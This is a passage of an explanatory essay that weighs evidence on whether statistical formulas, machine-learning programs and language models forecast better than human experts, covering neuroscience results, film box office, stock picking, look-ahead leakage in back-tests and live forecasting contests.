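For much of their careers, Kahneman had documented errors of judgment and Klein had studied skilled intuition in people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions, and that an expert's confidence is not a good substitute for either. The situation must offer valid cues, meaning signs reliably related to what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

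Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and found that the nurses were relying on real signs, several of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Poker players can also meet the conditions because good bets pay off over thousands of hands, even though luck decides many of them.

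Formulas have their clearest advantage where the cues are weak. Weak cues are hard to notice and easy to apply inconsistently, but a formula applies them the same way every time. Strong cues are easy to learn, and Kahneman and Klein know of no study in which experts overlooked a highly valid cue that a formula used. Formulas also do better in highly predictable work, where a person's only mistakes are lapses of attention. These results don't show that the experts were incompetent, because many of the tasks were ones that nobody could do well, and the formulas were often wrong too.

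Stock picking fails both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe forecasting the value of individual stocks as, to a good approximation, a "zero-validity environment", because prices already reflect public information. The feedback is also poor. The result of one pick a year is mostly luck, and an analyst learns very little even from a long career of such picks. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will prosper but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap.

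The validity of stock-picking cues is probably slightly above zero. The return patterns that McLean and Pontiff followed shrank after publication but did not vanish, which suggests that a few weak cues survive. If the validity were zero, a formula would be no better than an analyst, since applying a useless cue consistently gains nothing. A formula applied patiently should therefore have some advantage over human stock pickers. That advantage is much less secure than the one formulas have in predicting the behavior of parolees, who, unlike rival traders, don't change what they do because a parole board has bought a better formula. Broken-leg cases don't help analysts much either, because if everyone can see that a company's factory has burned down, the price has already fallen.

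### Language models and neuroscientists

The older formulas needed a person to turn each case into numbers. Language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, can work directly from a written description. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues tested whether these models could identify an experiment's actual result. They took summaries of recent papers from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a substantially different result. The task was to pick the real summary, so random guessing would score 50%.

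The 171 human experts, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from people who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on the item raised the human score to 66.2%. The language models averaged 81.4%, and every one of them beat the human average. The models did not write answers. Luo and colleagues used each model to calculate how predictable each version's text was, given the model's training, and counted the more predictable version as its choice.

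Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the papers and found no sign of it. The models did much worse when shown only the altered sentences, without the background and methods, so they were not simply picking up on odd wording. The models and the people also found different items difficult. The correlation in difficulty between them was 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another, so a team of both might do better than either.

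The test is easier than real scientific forecasting in one respect, because scientists write their summaries after seeing the results, and their choice of background and emphasis can hint at the outcome. The experts read the same hints, so the comparison is fair, but the models would probably have scored below 81.4% on plans written before the experiments. The comparison is also dated, since the models were small by current standards. Some with only 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training, did about as well as much larger ones. The result is still interesting because nobody chose the variables. Dawes had credited human experts with knowing what to look for, and these models had learned that from text.

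### The tasks that researchers could study

To compare an expert with a formula, a researcher needs many similar past cases, the same facts about each, and a measurable outcome. Kahneman and Klein list much the same requirements for building a formula, plus fairly stable conditions. The studies therefore come from settings that suit formulas. Parole boards and universities, for example, keep files and know within a few years who reoffended and who graduated.

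Dawes conceded that the outcomes in this literature were "short-term and unprofound", and explained that most other studies would have been infeasible. A university would rather know which applicants will have distinguished careers than which will get good first-year grades, but it would have to wait decades to find out. Dawes also argued that the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and that critics had failed for 25 years to produce a case in which the experts did better. This is a reasonable defence of formulas as forecasters, but parole and college grades are not a fair sample of well-defined tasks, so the experts' 6% of wins doesn't imply that they would win only 6% of all such tasks.

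Forecasting a film's box office resembles the tasks in these studies, because thousands of past releases have known budgets, casts and takings. Stock pickers have even more data, but they also face rivals who react to what they do. None of the 136 studies had a person or a formula make anything, so none of their tasks resembles producing a film.

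## Film forecasts tested on past releases

A film's takings get easier to forecast as its release approaches. A studio considering a script knows the story and perhaps a likely budget. Later it knows the cast. A month before release it can watch public interest build, and by the night before, it knows how many cinemas have booked the film. Researchers have tested programs at all of these stages, but a program's accuracy at a late stage is weak evidence of how accurate it would be at an early one.

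Nearly all of these tests are back-tests, in which a program forecasts past cases whose outcomes are already known. Back-tests are easy to run but prone to look-ahead leakage, in which the program's training data or inputs include information from after the forecast date. A mild form is very common in film-forecasting studies because researchers usually split their films at random into training and test sets, so a program may forecast a 1998 film after training on films from 2002.

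### From the script

More than 15,000 screenplays a year were registered with the Writers Guild of America in the mid-2000s, when about 700 films a year were made in the United States. Studios usually had three or four people read each script and recommend for or against it, and these readers often disagreed. Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang (2007), in *From Story Line to Box Office*, tested whether a program could help by predicting each film's return from its story alone. Studios keep about 55% of ticket sales, so they defined the return as

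(0.55 × US box office − production budget) / production budget

The researchers could find only 52 scripts in electronic form, so they used plot summaries that viewers had posted online for 281 films from 2001–2004. Three people with film training answered 22 yes-or-no questions about each story, such as whether the hero was sympathetic. Software counted the words and measured features of the writing, such as the number of sentences. The program used 200 of the films to build 1,000 decision trees, which are branching sets of simple rules, and averaged their forecasts.

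The program then placed 50 of the other 81 films, or 61.7%, on the correct side of the median return. Random guessing would get about half right, and the margin of error with 81 films is about 11 percentage points, so the program only just did better than chance. It placed 22 films above the median and was right about 16 of them, but it missed 25 others that beat the median.

The financial result looks better. The 30 films with the highest forecasts returned 5.1% as a group, while random sets of 30 lost 18.6% on average. These figures exclude DVDs and foreign sales. Random choice is also a weak benchmark, and a few hits can determine the return on 30 films. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Compute Me the Money*, Eliashberg said that many people in Hollywood thought his team had "lost it".

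The summaries may also have leaked information, because fans wrote them after seeing the finished films. Eliashberg and colleagues acknowledged that viewers might describe good films differently from bad ones. Two of the three predictors the trees used most were the number of sentences and the share in the passive voice, which both describe the fan's writing at least as much as the film's story.

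Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang (2010), in *Green-lighting Movie Scripts*, avoided that problem by using the actual scripts of 200 films from 1995–2006. They forecast US box office from the scripts and budgets, testing each group of 20 films with a model trained on the other 180. The table gives their squared errors on a logarithmic scale and their average absolute errors converted to multiples. A miss by a factor of 2 means a film forecast to take $40 million took $20 million or $80 million.

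| Method | Mean squared error | Typical miss, as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| New model, using script and budget | 0.870 | 1.98 |
| Assuming every film earns the same multiple of its budget | 0.927 | 2.01 |
| Regression on budget alone | 0.941 | 2.03 |
| The 2007 method | 0.946 | 2.05 |
| Ordinary regression on all the variables | 1.071 | 2.20 |

The new model ranked first, but adding script data to the budget improved the forecasts very little. The 2007 method did slightly worse than the naive rule it had beaten in the earlier study.

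Eliashberg and colleagues also made forecasts for two unfilmed scripts from an independent producer. For one, a $50 million film, the model's 90% range for US takings ran from $2.8 million to $182.9 million, which is too wide to plan around. The forecasts are more useful for Kokotajlo's task of reaching $10 million. If they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their medians and means imply about a 96% chance of passing $10 million for this film and about 57% for the other, a $15 million film. Much of that difference comes from the budgets, which anyone could compare without a program.

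### Companies that sell forecasts

The best-known commercial forecaster is Epagogix, a British company that predicts a film's takings from its script. According to Guinness World Records' *First computer film critic*, human readers first score the script on hundreds of variables, and software then compares the scores with those of earlier films. When a mailing-list member credited the system with "better-than-human performance", Chow (2007) replied in *AI-completeness* that people have to read the screenplay and make judgments about it before the neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, can do anything. Any success for Epagogix is therefore the joint result of human judgment and software.

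The company claims to be accurate to within $10 million, which is less demanding than it sounds. Guessing $10 million every time would meet that standard for any film that takes less than $20 million. More than half of the films that De Vany and Walls studied took less than $20 million in 2007 dollars.

Epagogix made a much more impressive forecast in a test for a hedge fund, predicting that *Lucky You*, a 2007 poker drama with Drew Barrymore, would take only $7 million. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What People Want (and How to Predict It)* reports that the film cost $50 million and took $6 million. A forecast based on the budget alone would have been nearer $60 million. However, this is only one film, and a company naturally publicizes its best forecasts.

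The evidence from Epagogix's work for studios is weaker. The Irish Times' *Hollywood’s best friend at the box office just might be an algorithm* mentions unnamed executives who found its analysis eerily accurate, but their praise doesn't include an error rate. The company's founder, Meaney, told the newspaper that the system was not perfect and worked mainly for Hollywood films aimed at American audiences. Techdirt's *In Hollywood Not Even Computers Know Anything* objected that companies selling hit predictions offered only small samples of successes, without independent verification.

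Later companies have much the same problem. *A Computer Is Deciding What Movies You're Going to Watch Next* (Huddleston, 2017) describes Vault, an Israeli startup that forecasts box-office takings from a screenplay or trailer. Vault said that about 75% of its forecasts came "pretty close", which is too vague to show how accurate they were, and it failed to predict the success of *Get Out*. *AI Algorithm Predicts Box-office Success (Sort Of)* (Celluloid Junkie, 2016) reports that ScriptBook, a Belgian rival, had not demonstrated its software widely and that the software ignored casting and release plans. A program might still forecast well without that information, but outsiders would need its full list of past forecasts to check.

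### With the cast and release planned

In *How to Predict a Movie's Success at the Box Office*, Sharda and Delen (2006) gave a neural network seven facts about each of 834 films from 1998 to 2002: its age rating, release month, genre, star value, level of special effects, expected number of screens, and whether it was a sequel. The network placed each film in one of nine box-office classes, from under $1 million to over $200 million.

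The neural network described in *Predicting box office success of motion pictures with neural networks* (2006) sorted films into nine revenue classes. It chose the right class 37% of the time, and was right or one class off 75% of the time. Oklahoma State University's *OSU software predicts a movie's fate before its release* (2005) misstated the first result, announcing that the system could predict "exactly how much revenue" a film would generate 37% of the time. If the nine classes were equally full, random guesses would be right 11% of the time, and always guessing the middle class would be within one class a third of the time. The network clearly did better than chance, and much better than the other statistical methods in the 2006 article. The article compared only programs and did not test human forecasters.

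Sharda said in The Engineer's *Blockbuster or flop* that investors can usually consider all of these variables while deciding whether to make a film. That is doubtful for the number of screens, which is only a plan before filming. Nearer release, distributors and cinema owners set the final number partly by how many people they expect to come, so a program that uses this number is also using their forecast. More screens also let a film sell more tickets.

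The network correctly predicted that *Spider-Man*, *Shrek* and the first Harry Potter film would be blockbusters. It badly underestimated *My Big Fat Greek Wedding*, a low-budget romantic comedy without major stars that became a huge hit. An investor would have gained far more from a correct forecast for that film, since most people already expected Harry Potter to sell tickets.

### Close to release

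Mestyán, Yasseri and Kertész (2012), in *Early Prediction of Movie Box Office Success based on Wikipedia Activity*, forecast the first-weekend takings of 312 films released in the United States in 2010. They recorded how many people had viewed each film's Wikipedia page, how many had edited it, how many edits they had made, and how many cinemas showed the film. With data from about a month before release, a simple regression accounted for 77% of the variation in takings (R² = 0.77).

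R² in dollars makes the model look better than it would be for most films, because it depends heavily on the biggest openings. The model did well on *Iron Man 2*, *Toy Story 3* and *Inception*, but it did badly on small films such as *Animal Kingdom* and even forecast negative takings for some of them. Someone trying to tell whether a modest film will reach $10 million needs forecasts that are accurate for small films.

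The Wikipedia figures all came from before the forecast date, so they contained no information about the outcome. The cinema count, however, was from the opening weekend, and distributors may not have settled it a month earlier. The cinema count alone predicted takings about as well as page views alone did, and the two together did clearly better, so page views added information to what the film trade already knew.

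Mestyán and colleagues describe an earlier study that achieved the highest score, an R² of 0.97, using the volume of Twitter posts on the night before release. It covered only 24 films, most of them successful, and used the same films to build and test the model. When Mestyán and colleagues did the same with their own model, its R² a month before release rose from 0.77 to more than 0.92. Much of the Twitter study's apparent accuracy may therefore come from its small and favorable sample.

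Even a perfect forecast made the night before release would be little help in choosing which films to make. A producer with 200 scripts and enough money for five films can't use Twitter posts to choose among them, because the posts appear only after a film has been cast, shot and advertised. Mestyán and colleagues attribute most of these posts to marketing campaigns. Studios probably advertise most heavily the films they expect to succeed, and if so, the posts partly reflect the studios' own forecasts. A late forecast can still help a cinema decide which film to show on its largest screen.

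### Language models and hindsight

Unlike the older systems, a language model can process a synopsis without anyone scoring it first. It also makes leakage much harder to avoid, because a model trained on articles about *Inception* may draw on reports that the film was a hit instead of predicting its success from the synopsis.

Alipour-Vaezi and Tsui (2024), in *Data-Driven Portfolio Management for Motion Pictures Industry*, used ChatGPT to rate the fame of each film's director, writer and lead actor from 0 to 10. Conventional programs combined these ratings with facts such as budget, genre and running time for about 6,000 films from 1980–2020. The programs first sorted the films into three bands by takings, then forecast a figure within each band. On 40 films from 2022, the forecasts were off by 17.07% on average. The sorting step put 6 of the 40 in the wrong band (15%, though the paper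 gives 12.5%).

These forecasts were made after release, and two of the inputs contain strong hints about the outcome. An average miss of 17% would be extraordinary for forecasts made before release. One of the two inputs is the number of people who had rated the film on IMDb, an online film database, and people mostly rate films after seeing them. The other is the fame ratings, which ChatGPT gave years after most of the films came out, so a director's rating could reflect the success of the film being forecast. Without the fame ratings, R² within the two lower bands fell from 0.72–0.91 to 0.21–0.27. Fame probably does sell tickets, but a drop that large suggests that the ratings reflected a lot of hindsight.

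Alipour-Vaezi and Tsui consulted five human experts, but only to check ChatGPT's fame ratings of 100 celebrities. The experts did not forecast any film's box-office revenue.

In *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs* (2025), Agah, Kim and colleagues at the cable company Comcast used Llama models to rank new films by how popular they would become on the company's platform. They took more care over timing by using films that came out 6 to 12 months after the models' training data ended, so that data could not have included the films' success. The models were given each film's genre, synopsis, cast, crew and awards, among other details. The awards could still have hinted at a film's success if Comcast's records included any won after release.

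The largest model ranked the most popular film first 28% more often than a simpler program that compared each film's description with recent hits. The simpler program did so twice as often as a random ordering, so the largest model succeeded about 2.6 times as often as chance. Agah and colleagues report only these relative gains, so the largest model may still have been wrong most of the time. When given only the genre, it did far worse than the simpler program.

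This is better evidence of foresight than the test on 40 films, but it concerns choosing a film from a menu at home, which takes less effort than going out and buying a ticket. Agah and colleagues suggest using the method to help Comcast's human editors, who already choose new films to promote, but they did not test the models against those editors.

### What an average error can hide

The average percentage error that Alipour-Vaezi and Tsui report also has a weakness unrelated to leakage. It counts every film equally, although a few films make most of the money. MIT Sloan Management Review cites an economist's estimate that 6% of films earned 80% of the industry's profits over a decade. If a program forecasts nine small films accurately but badly underestimates one hit, its average error can still be low, even though the hit may earn more than the other nine combined.

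| Films | Actual takings, each | Forecast, each | Error | Total dollars missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine small films | $20 million | $18 million | 10% | $18 million |
| One hit | $800 million | $400 million | 50% | $400 million |

A low average percentage error can hide a large miss on the film that earns the most. Suppose a program's forecasts are off by 10% for nine films that took $180 million in total, and 50% too low for a tenth that took $800 million. The average error is 14%, but the program missed $418 million of the $980 million the ten films took, or 43%. A studio that relied on the forecasts would have badly undervalued the only film that mattered much to its results that year. Weighting each error by the film's takings would expose the problem. Alipour-Vaezi and Tsui report a weighted average error of 15.03%, but they excluded films that took $1 billion or more from their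 within-band models as outliers.

Percentage errors also favor low forecasts. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, but one that is too high can be wrong by any amount. Suppose a film is equally likely to take $10 million or $100 million. Forecasting $10 million gives an average error of 45%, while forecasting the true average of $55 million gives about 248%. A program trained to minimize this measure would learn to forecast $10 million.

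### The missing human forecasters

None of these studies compared a program's forecasts with a person's for the same films, which is a serious gap in the evidence on whether algorithms outperform humans. Part of the reason is that people suffer from look-ahead leakage too. Researchers can't fairly test a studio reader on the script of *Spider-Man* today, because the reader already knows the film was a hit. In the parole and college studies, the experts had recorded their forecasts before the outcomes were known, but studios seldom publish their readers' reports.

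The evidence on human forecasts at the script stage is mostly anecdotal. MIT Sloan Management Review describes studios' predictions before filming as "often wildly inaccurate". The Ringer (2016) quotes the screenwriter William Goldman's verdict on Hollywood, "nobody knows anything", but also reports that the analyst Joshua Lynn predicted the failure of *R.I.P.D.* at least six months before its release. Programs that typically miss by a factor of two might well beat the average studio executive, but testing this would require the executives' error rates, which are not available.

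Closer to release, the best public source of human forecasts for comparison is the Hollywood Stock Exchange, an online game in which several hundred thousand players trade shares in films with pretend money. A price of H$60 means that players expect the film to take $60 million in its first four weekends. Informa Connect, a conference organizer, gives the example of *The Da Vinci Code*, for which the exchange forecast $207 million and the film took almost $206 million. One film is not enough to estimate the exchange's error rate, just as *Lucky You* is not enough to estimate Epagogix's. MIT Sloan Management Review, without giving figures, cites a study that found the exchange's forecasts quite accurate and comparable to those of the best experts.

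Studios also commission audience surveys, known as tracking, to estimate a film's opening weekend takings. Tracking estimates and exchange prices would have been suitable benchmarks for the Wikipedia model, since all three forecast takings shortly before release, but Mestyán and colleagues compared their model only with the cinema count and the Twitter model.

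## Stock selection tested on past data

Stock analysts, unlike studio readers, regularly publish their forecasts. A brokerage analyst sets a target price for a share, a database records it with its date, and anyone can later check it against the actual price. Researchers can therefore compare a program's forecast with an analyst's forecast of the same thing from the same starting date.

### An AI analyst against human analysts

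*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes an "AI analyst" that forecast the year-end prices of American shares. The program used companies' accounts, the text of their official filings, industry data and economic statistics, but not human analysts' forecasts. All of this data predated the human forecast that the program was compared with. The program combined five machine-learning methods and trained only on data from the previous five years, so for a 2010 forecast it trained on 2005–2009.

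The researchers collected 685,888 target prices from 10,287 analysts and tested the program on data from 2001 to 2016. The program came closer to the actual price than the analyst 53.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for an ordinary regression. Simple formulas matched the experts in the older studies of parole and college grades, but in this study only the more flexible methods did.

More accurate price forecasts do not always lead to better stock choices. Suppose an analyst expects share A to rise 30% and share B to rise 20%, while a program forecasts 7% for both. If A then rises 12% and B rises 2%, the program is off by 5 points on each share and the analyst by 18. But the analyst correctly ranked A above B, while the program's equal forecasts gave no basis for choosing between them.

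Cao and colleagues therefore also tested a strategy of buying, each month, the shares for which the program's forecast was higher than the median analyst's and betting against the others. It earned an excess return of 0.84–0.92% a month, or 10–11% a year, which suggests that the program was often right when its forecasts differed from the analysts'.

The analysts did better on small, thinly traded companies, on companies whose value lay in intangible assets such as patents, and in industries going through a crisis. These resemble Meehl's broken-leg cases, where a person knows something important that the formula's inputs leave out. The program did better when there was a lot of public information. When the researchers added the analysts' forecasts to its inputs, the combination beat 57.3% of the analysts' forecasts. IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023) gives the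 figure as 57.8% and reports that the combination also beat the program alone in most years.

These percentages predate the study's final publication. In the journal version, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) still conclude that the program outperforms most analysts, now at predicting returns, and that adding human forecasts substantially reduces extreme errors. They also found that analysts whose employers had invested in AI caught up once new kinds of data became available. The study is good evidence that software could outperform a typical analyst by a modest margin, but it isn't evidence about the best analysts.

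### Thirty years of adjusted mutual funds

Fund managers do something closer to Kokotajlo's task, because they have to choose stocks as well as value them. Ed deHaan of Stanford and three colleagues tested whether a program could have improved the past portfolios of about 3,300 American mutual funds. *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) describes the test. The program first learned from 1980–1990 data how 170 public variables related to later returns. Then, once a quarter until 2020, it replaced some of each fund's weaker holdings with similar stocks that had better forecasts, or with an index fund. It kept the fund's risk and number of stocks roughly the same. After each quarter, the researchers restored the manager's real holdings and the program started again.

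The program was a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, and the researchers retrained it every year on all the data up to that point, according to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025). The managers had earned an average excess return of $2.8 million a quarter. The program's changes added $17.1 million to that, and it beat 93% of the managers. The abstract of deHaan's talk *The Trading Value of Public Information* gives lower figures, apparently from a later version: $2.6 million for the managers, $12.7 million added by the program, and 90% of managers beaten.

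The researchers don't claim that anyone could earn such profits today. In the experiment, only one fund at a time had the tool. Suzie Noh, one of the four, told Walsh that if every investor used it, "much of the advantage would go away", as the theory of efficient markets would predict. Real funds may have lost their advantage in a similar way. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* reports that AI-driven hedge funds outperformed others by about half a percentage point a month before 2017, but not measurably afterwards.

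The program also used random forests, which took their standard form in 2001, so no manager in 1990 could have used one. DeHaan, quoted in *This Stanford professor built a ‘Terminator’ AI fund manager* (McKenna, 2025), described the study as a thought experiment about the money that managers "left on the table" because processing so much public information was too expensive.

Much of the improvement came from removing bad holdings. When the researchers let the program choose whole portfolios, it put an average of 42% of the money into index funds. That is sensible investing, but it doesn't help with Kokotajlo's task, because a fund that holds the whole market can never be the best of a thousand stocks.

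### Weak signals in large numbers

Both of these programs rely on an idea that Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) made prominent in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*. They used machine learning to predict the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 American stocks between 1957 and 2016. The inputs were 94 characteristics of each stock, such as its size and recent price trend, along with its industry and the state of the economy. Their best neural networks had an R² of only about 0.4% on months they had not been trained on.

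An R² of 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of √0.004, or about 0.063. If forecasts and returns follow bell curves, the program would place a stock in the correct half of the market with probability

1/2 + arcsin(0.063)/π ≈ 52%

For a single stock, that accuracy is barely better than a coin toss. But if the program makes 100 independent bets, it has about a 62% chance of getting more than half of them right. With 1,000 bets the chance rises to 89%, and with 10,000 success is almost certain. Real stocks tend to move together, so 1,000 holdings amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent bets, but the program also gets a new set of holdings every month.

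Gu, Kelly and Xiu simulated buying the tenth of stocks with the highest forecast returns and betting against the tenth with the lowest. This strategy's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was 1.35 before trading costs, compared with about 0.5 for holding the American stock market. The ratio is an investment's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its returns.

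Some of that performance depends on hindsight about which facts to give the program. One of the 94 characteristics is how fast a company's assets have grown. Researchers did not single it out as a predictor of returns until the 2000s, yet the back-test used it for forecasts dated in the 1980s. Lehigh University's *Are Machine Learning Investment Returns Overstated?* describes an attempt to avoid this problem by limiting the program to what an investor could have done at the time. One of the researchers, Yan, says machine learning still made money, but that the gains were "not even close" to those in earlier studies.

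A timing error can distort results even more. In a 2023 study, van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira trained a random forest to predict analysts' mistakes about company earnings, and trading on its predictions earned an excess return of 1.54% a month. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, traced the result to look-ahead leakage, the use of information that would not have been available at the time of the forecast. Once they removed it, the whole excess return disappeared, and simple linear models forecast just as accurately.

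### Models that recall the outcome

Language models can recall past share prices, just as they can recall past hit films. Even Kokotajlo's stock task could therefore be easy in a back-test, because a model trained on text from 2024 may recall which stock did best in 2023 rather than predict it.

It takes very little recall to make a useless forecaster look skilled. If a model recalls the answer in 10% of cases and guesses at random in the rest, it will be right

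0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 50% = 55%

of the time. That is better than the 52% implied by Gu, Kelly and Xiu's result, but it would fall to 50% as soon as the model had to forecast the real future.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) measures recall directly. Llama-3.3-70B was given only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" also allowed as an answer. Because the model had no news to reason from, any confident answer had to come from its training. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, it gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Kodak had announced a large government loan the day before, and its shares had risen by as much as 318%. For dates after the model's training data ended in December 2023, its average probability of answering "up" or "down" fell almost to zero.

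Gao and colleagues then had the model rate real headlines as good, neutral or bad news for a share. Before the cutoff, each step up in its rating went with a 0.21 percentage point higher next-day return. Where the model's recall for a company and date was one standard deviation stronger, this effect was 0.067 points larger, or about a third. The extra effect disappeared in 2024, when the model had nothing to recall. Leakage therefore made the forecasts look better than they were, but they may still have had some value without it.

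Complete trading systems show a larger drop. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five systems built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The systems traded Nasdaq-100 shares in mid-2021 and again in the second half of 2024. The market rose 13–14% in both periods, but the systems' returns were 50–72% lower in the second. When the researchers altered the news and prices given to the systems, 69–82% of the predictions stayed the same.

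The researchers conclude that such systems "are not trading; they are regurgitating history", a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Results from two half-year periods can differ by luck, and the systems' designers may have tuned them to older markets. A prediction can also rightly stay the same if the altered facts weren't very important. But the same study found that leading models correctly answered more than 85% of questions about past prices and market events, so memory probably caused much of the drop.

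Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models given such instructions still recalled past figures, even when researchers had hidden identifying details.

### Costs, missing companies and lucky winners

Even without leakage, a back-test can mislead by leaving out trading costs, as many do. These costs include commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices. An investor with a portfolio like the AI analyst's might hold $100 of shares and $100 of bets against other shares. Replacing half of each side every month would mean $200 of trades. At 0.2% per dollar traded, this would cost $0.40 a month, nearly half of the 0.84–0.92% monthly excess return that Cao and colleagues found. Small companies' shares usually cost more to trade, so trading costs could cancel all the gains of a strategy that depends on them.

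Survivorship bias arises when a back-test includes only companies that still exist. Suppose an investor buys equal amounts of 100 companies, 90 of them gain 10%, and the other 10 go bankrupt and become worthless. The investor's return is

0.90 × 10% − 0.10 × 100% = −1%

A researcher who starts from today's list of companies will see only the 90 survivors and report a gain of 10%. The effect is usually much smaller than this. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year. But the effect can be much larger when researchers choose a few famous companies, as they did in several tests of language-model traders. In the paper's own long back-test, buying and holding Tesla returned about 38% a year on average, compared with 6.7% for randomly selected large companies.

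Repeated trials are a third problem. If researchers test 20 worthless strategies, and each has a 5% chance of passing a statistical test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Readers usually see only the one that passed. Short tests make this worse, because the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about 1/√T after T years. The best of 20 such strategies will on average be 1.87 standard errors above zero. After six months it will therefore have a Sharpe ratio of about

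1.87 / √0.5 ≈ 2.6

This is almost the same as the Sharpe ratio of 2.68 that the makers of FinMem, a language-model trading system, reported for about six months of trading Tesla. The similarity shows that six months with one stock is far too little to rule out luck, though it doesn't show that they tried 20 versions.

### Language-model traders tested again

Li, Kim and colleagues first repeated FinMem's original test, in which its makers had reported a gain of 62% on Tesla while the shares lost 20%. In the repeat, FinMem gained 20% with one version of GPT-4o and 5% with another. Both results beat holding Tesla but were far below the original gain, and on Netflix both versions did worse than holding the stock.

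They then ran FinMem and a similar system, FinAgent, on historical data from 2004 to 2024, including trading commissions. They drew the stocks from the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as it stood at the start of each test period, and kept companies that later left the stock exchange. On randomly selected stocks, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, FinAgent returned 4.5%, and FinMem lost slightly. On stocks that had recently been rising, FinAgent returned 14.0% a year, compared with 9.9% for buying and holding, but it took much more risk relative to its average return. Neither system had a statistically significant excess return in any setting the researchers analysed.

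Both systems decide when to buy and sell a given stock, whereas Kokotajlo asked which stock to choose. In a part of the experiment closer to his task, the researchers used the stock-selecting component of FinCon, another language-model system, and held the stocks it chose. These returned 6.9% a year, hardly more than the 6.7% from random selection. A simple rule of buying the least volatile stocks returned 7.9%, with far smaller swings.

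The failure of these systems is more convincing because GPT-4o's training text covered most of the test period, and this leakage should have helped them. But the result applies only to particular systems built on GPT-4o, which is now old, and stronger models might trade better.

*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on market data from after their training data ended. Thirteen models each started with $100,000 of simulated money and traded 20 large American stocks once a day from March to June 2025. Equal holdings of all 20 stocks gained 0.4%. Eight of the models did better, gaining between 1.1% and 2.5%, although the abstract says that most models struggled to beat this benchmark. GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time, gained 0.3%.

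A lead of two percentage points over four months is weak evidence of skill. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times over the same 82 trading days, so the repeats couldn't show how the models would do in another market. In two other periods they compared, every model did worse than the benchmark while prices were falling and better while they were rising. They also left out trading costs. A model that traded a tenth of its portfolio each day would trade 8.2 times the portfolio's value over the test. If trading cost 0.1% of the amount traded, that would reduce its return by 0.8 percentage points, a large part of even the best model's lead.

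### Models trained only on the past

The most direct way to prevent leakage is to train a language model only on text from before the forecast date. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, did this with dated web pages, saving a new version of their model for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. They used each version to turn news into numbers, from which they forecast returns. The resulting portfolios had positive Sharpe ratios, close to those from models that had also been trained on text from after the forecast date. This suggests that, at least for this way of using a model, most of the apparent skill did not come from leakage.

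*DatedGPT* (2026) used another family of models with dated training text to judge whether news was good or bad for a share. Leakage inflated the return linked to a model's judgment by an estimated 0.12 to 0.40 percentage points in three of the models tested. That is a lot for a single judgment, so the damage from leakage seems to depend heavily on how researchers use the model. But the models without leakage could still predict next-day returns to some extent.

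This result and those of Cao and deHaan, whose programs also learned only from earlier years, are good evidence that software can find some real information about future returns in public data. They are weaker evidence that a saver could profit from it. A positive Sharpe ratio means only that a portfolio did better than a safe asset, and an index fund usually does that too. Strategies based on daily news also require frequent trading, so they are especially sensitive to trading costs.

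The newest models do not yet have enough unseen market history for a conclusive test. If a model's training data ended six months ago, a back-test without leakage can cover only those six months. The forecaster in the earlier 1,000-stock example needed about five years to show its skill, even with 100 stocks at a time, and a model released today would be long out of date by then.

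## Live contests and real money

In a live test, forecasters commit to their predictions in advance. This rules out look-ahead leakage because, as *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) points out, a model can't have trained on answers that don't exist yet.

Live tests also prevent leakage through web search. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a system that seemed slightly more accurate than a human crowd on 177 old questions. The system was ahead only after its makers statistically adjusted its probabilities, and they did not adjust the crowd's. Its searches may also have returned articles from after the forecast date, because Google dated some pages wrongly. An informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

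Live tests are slow because someone has to write new questions, recruit people to answer them, and wait for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) estimates that a model needs about 50 days of forecasts before its score is reliable, and telling two good forecasters apart can take years.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasting contests score probabilities over many questions, because an event given an 80% chance can fail to happen without the forecast being wrong. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

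Metaculus, a forecasting website, uses a logarithmic score to compare two forecasters. For a team of bots against a team of professionals, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

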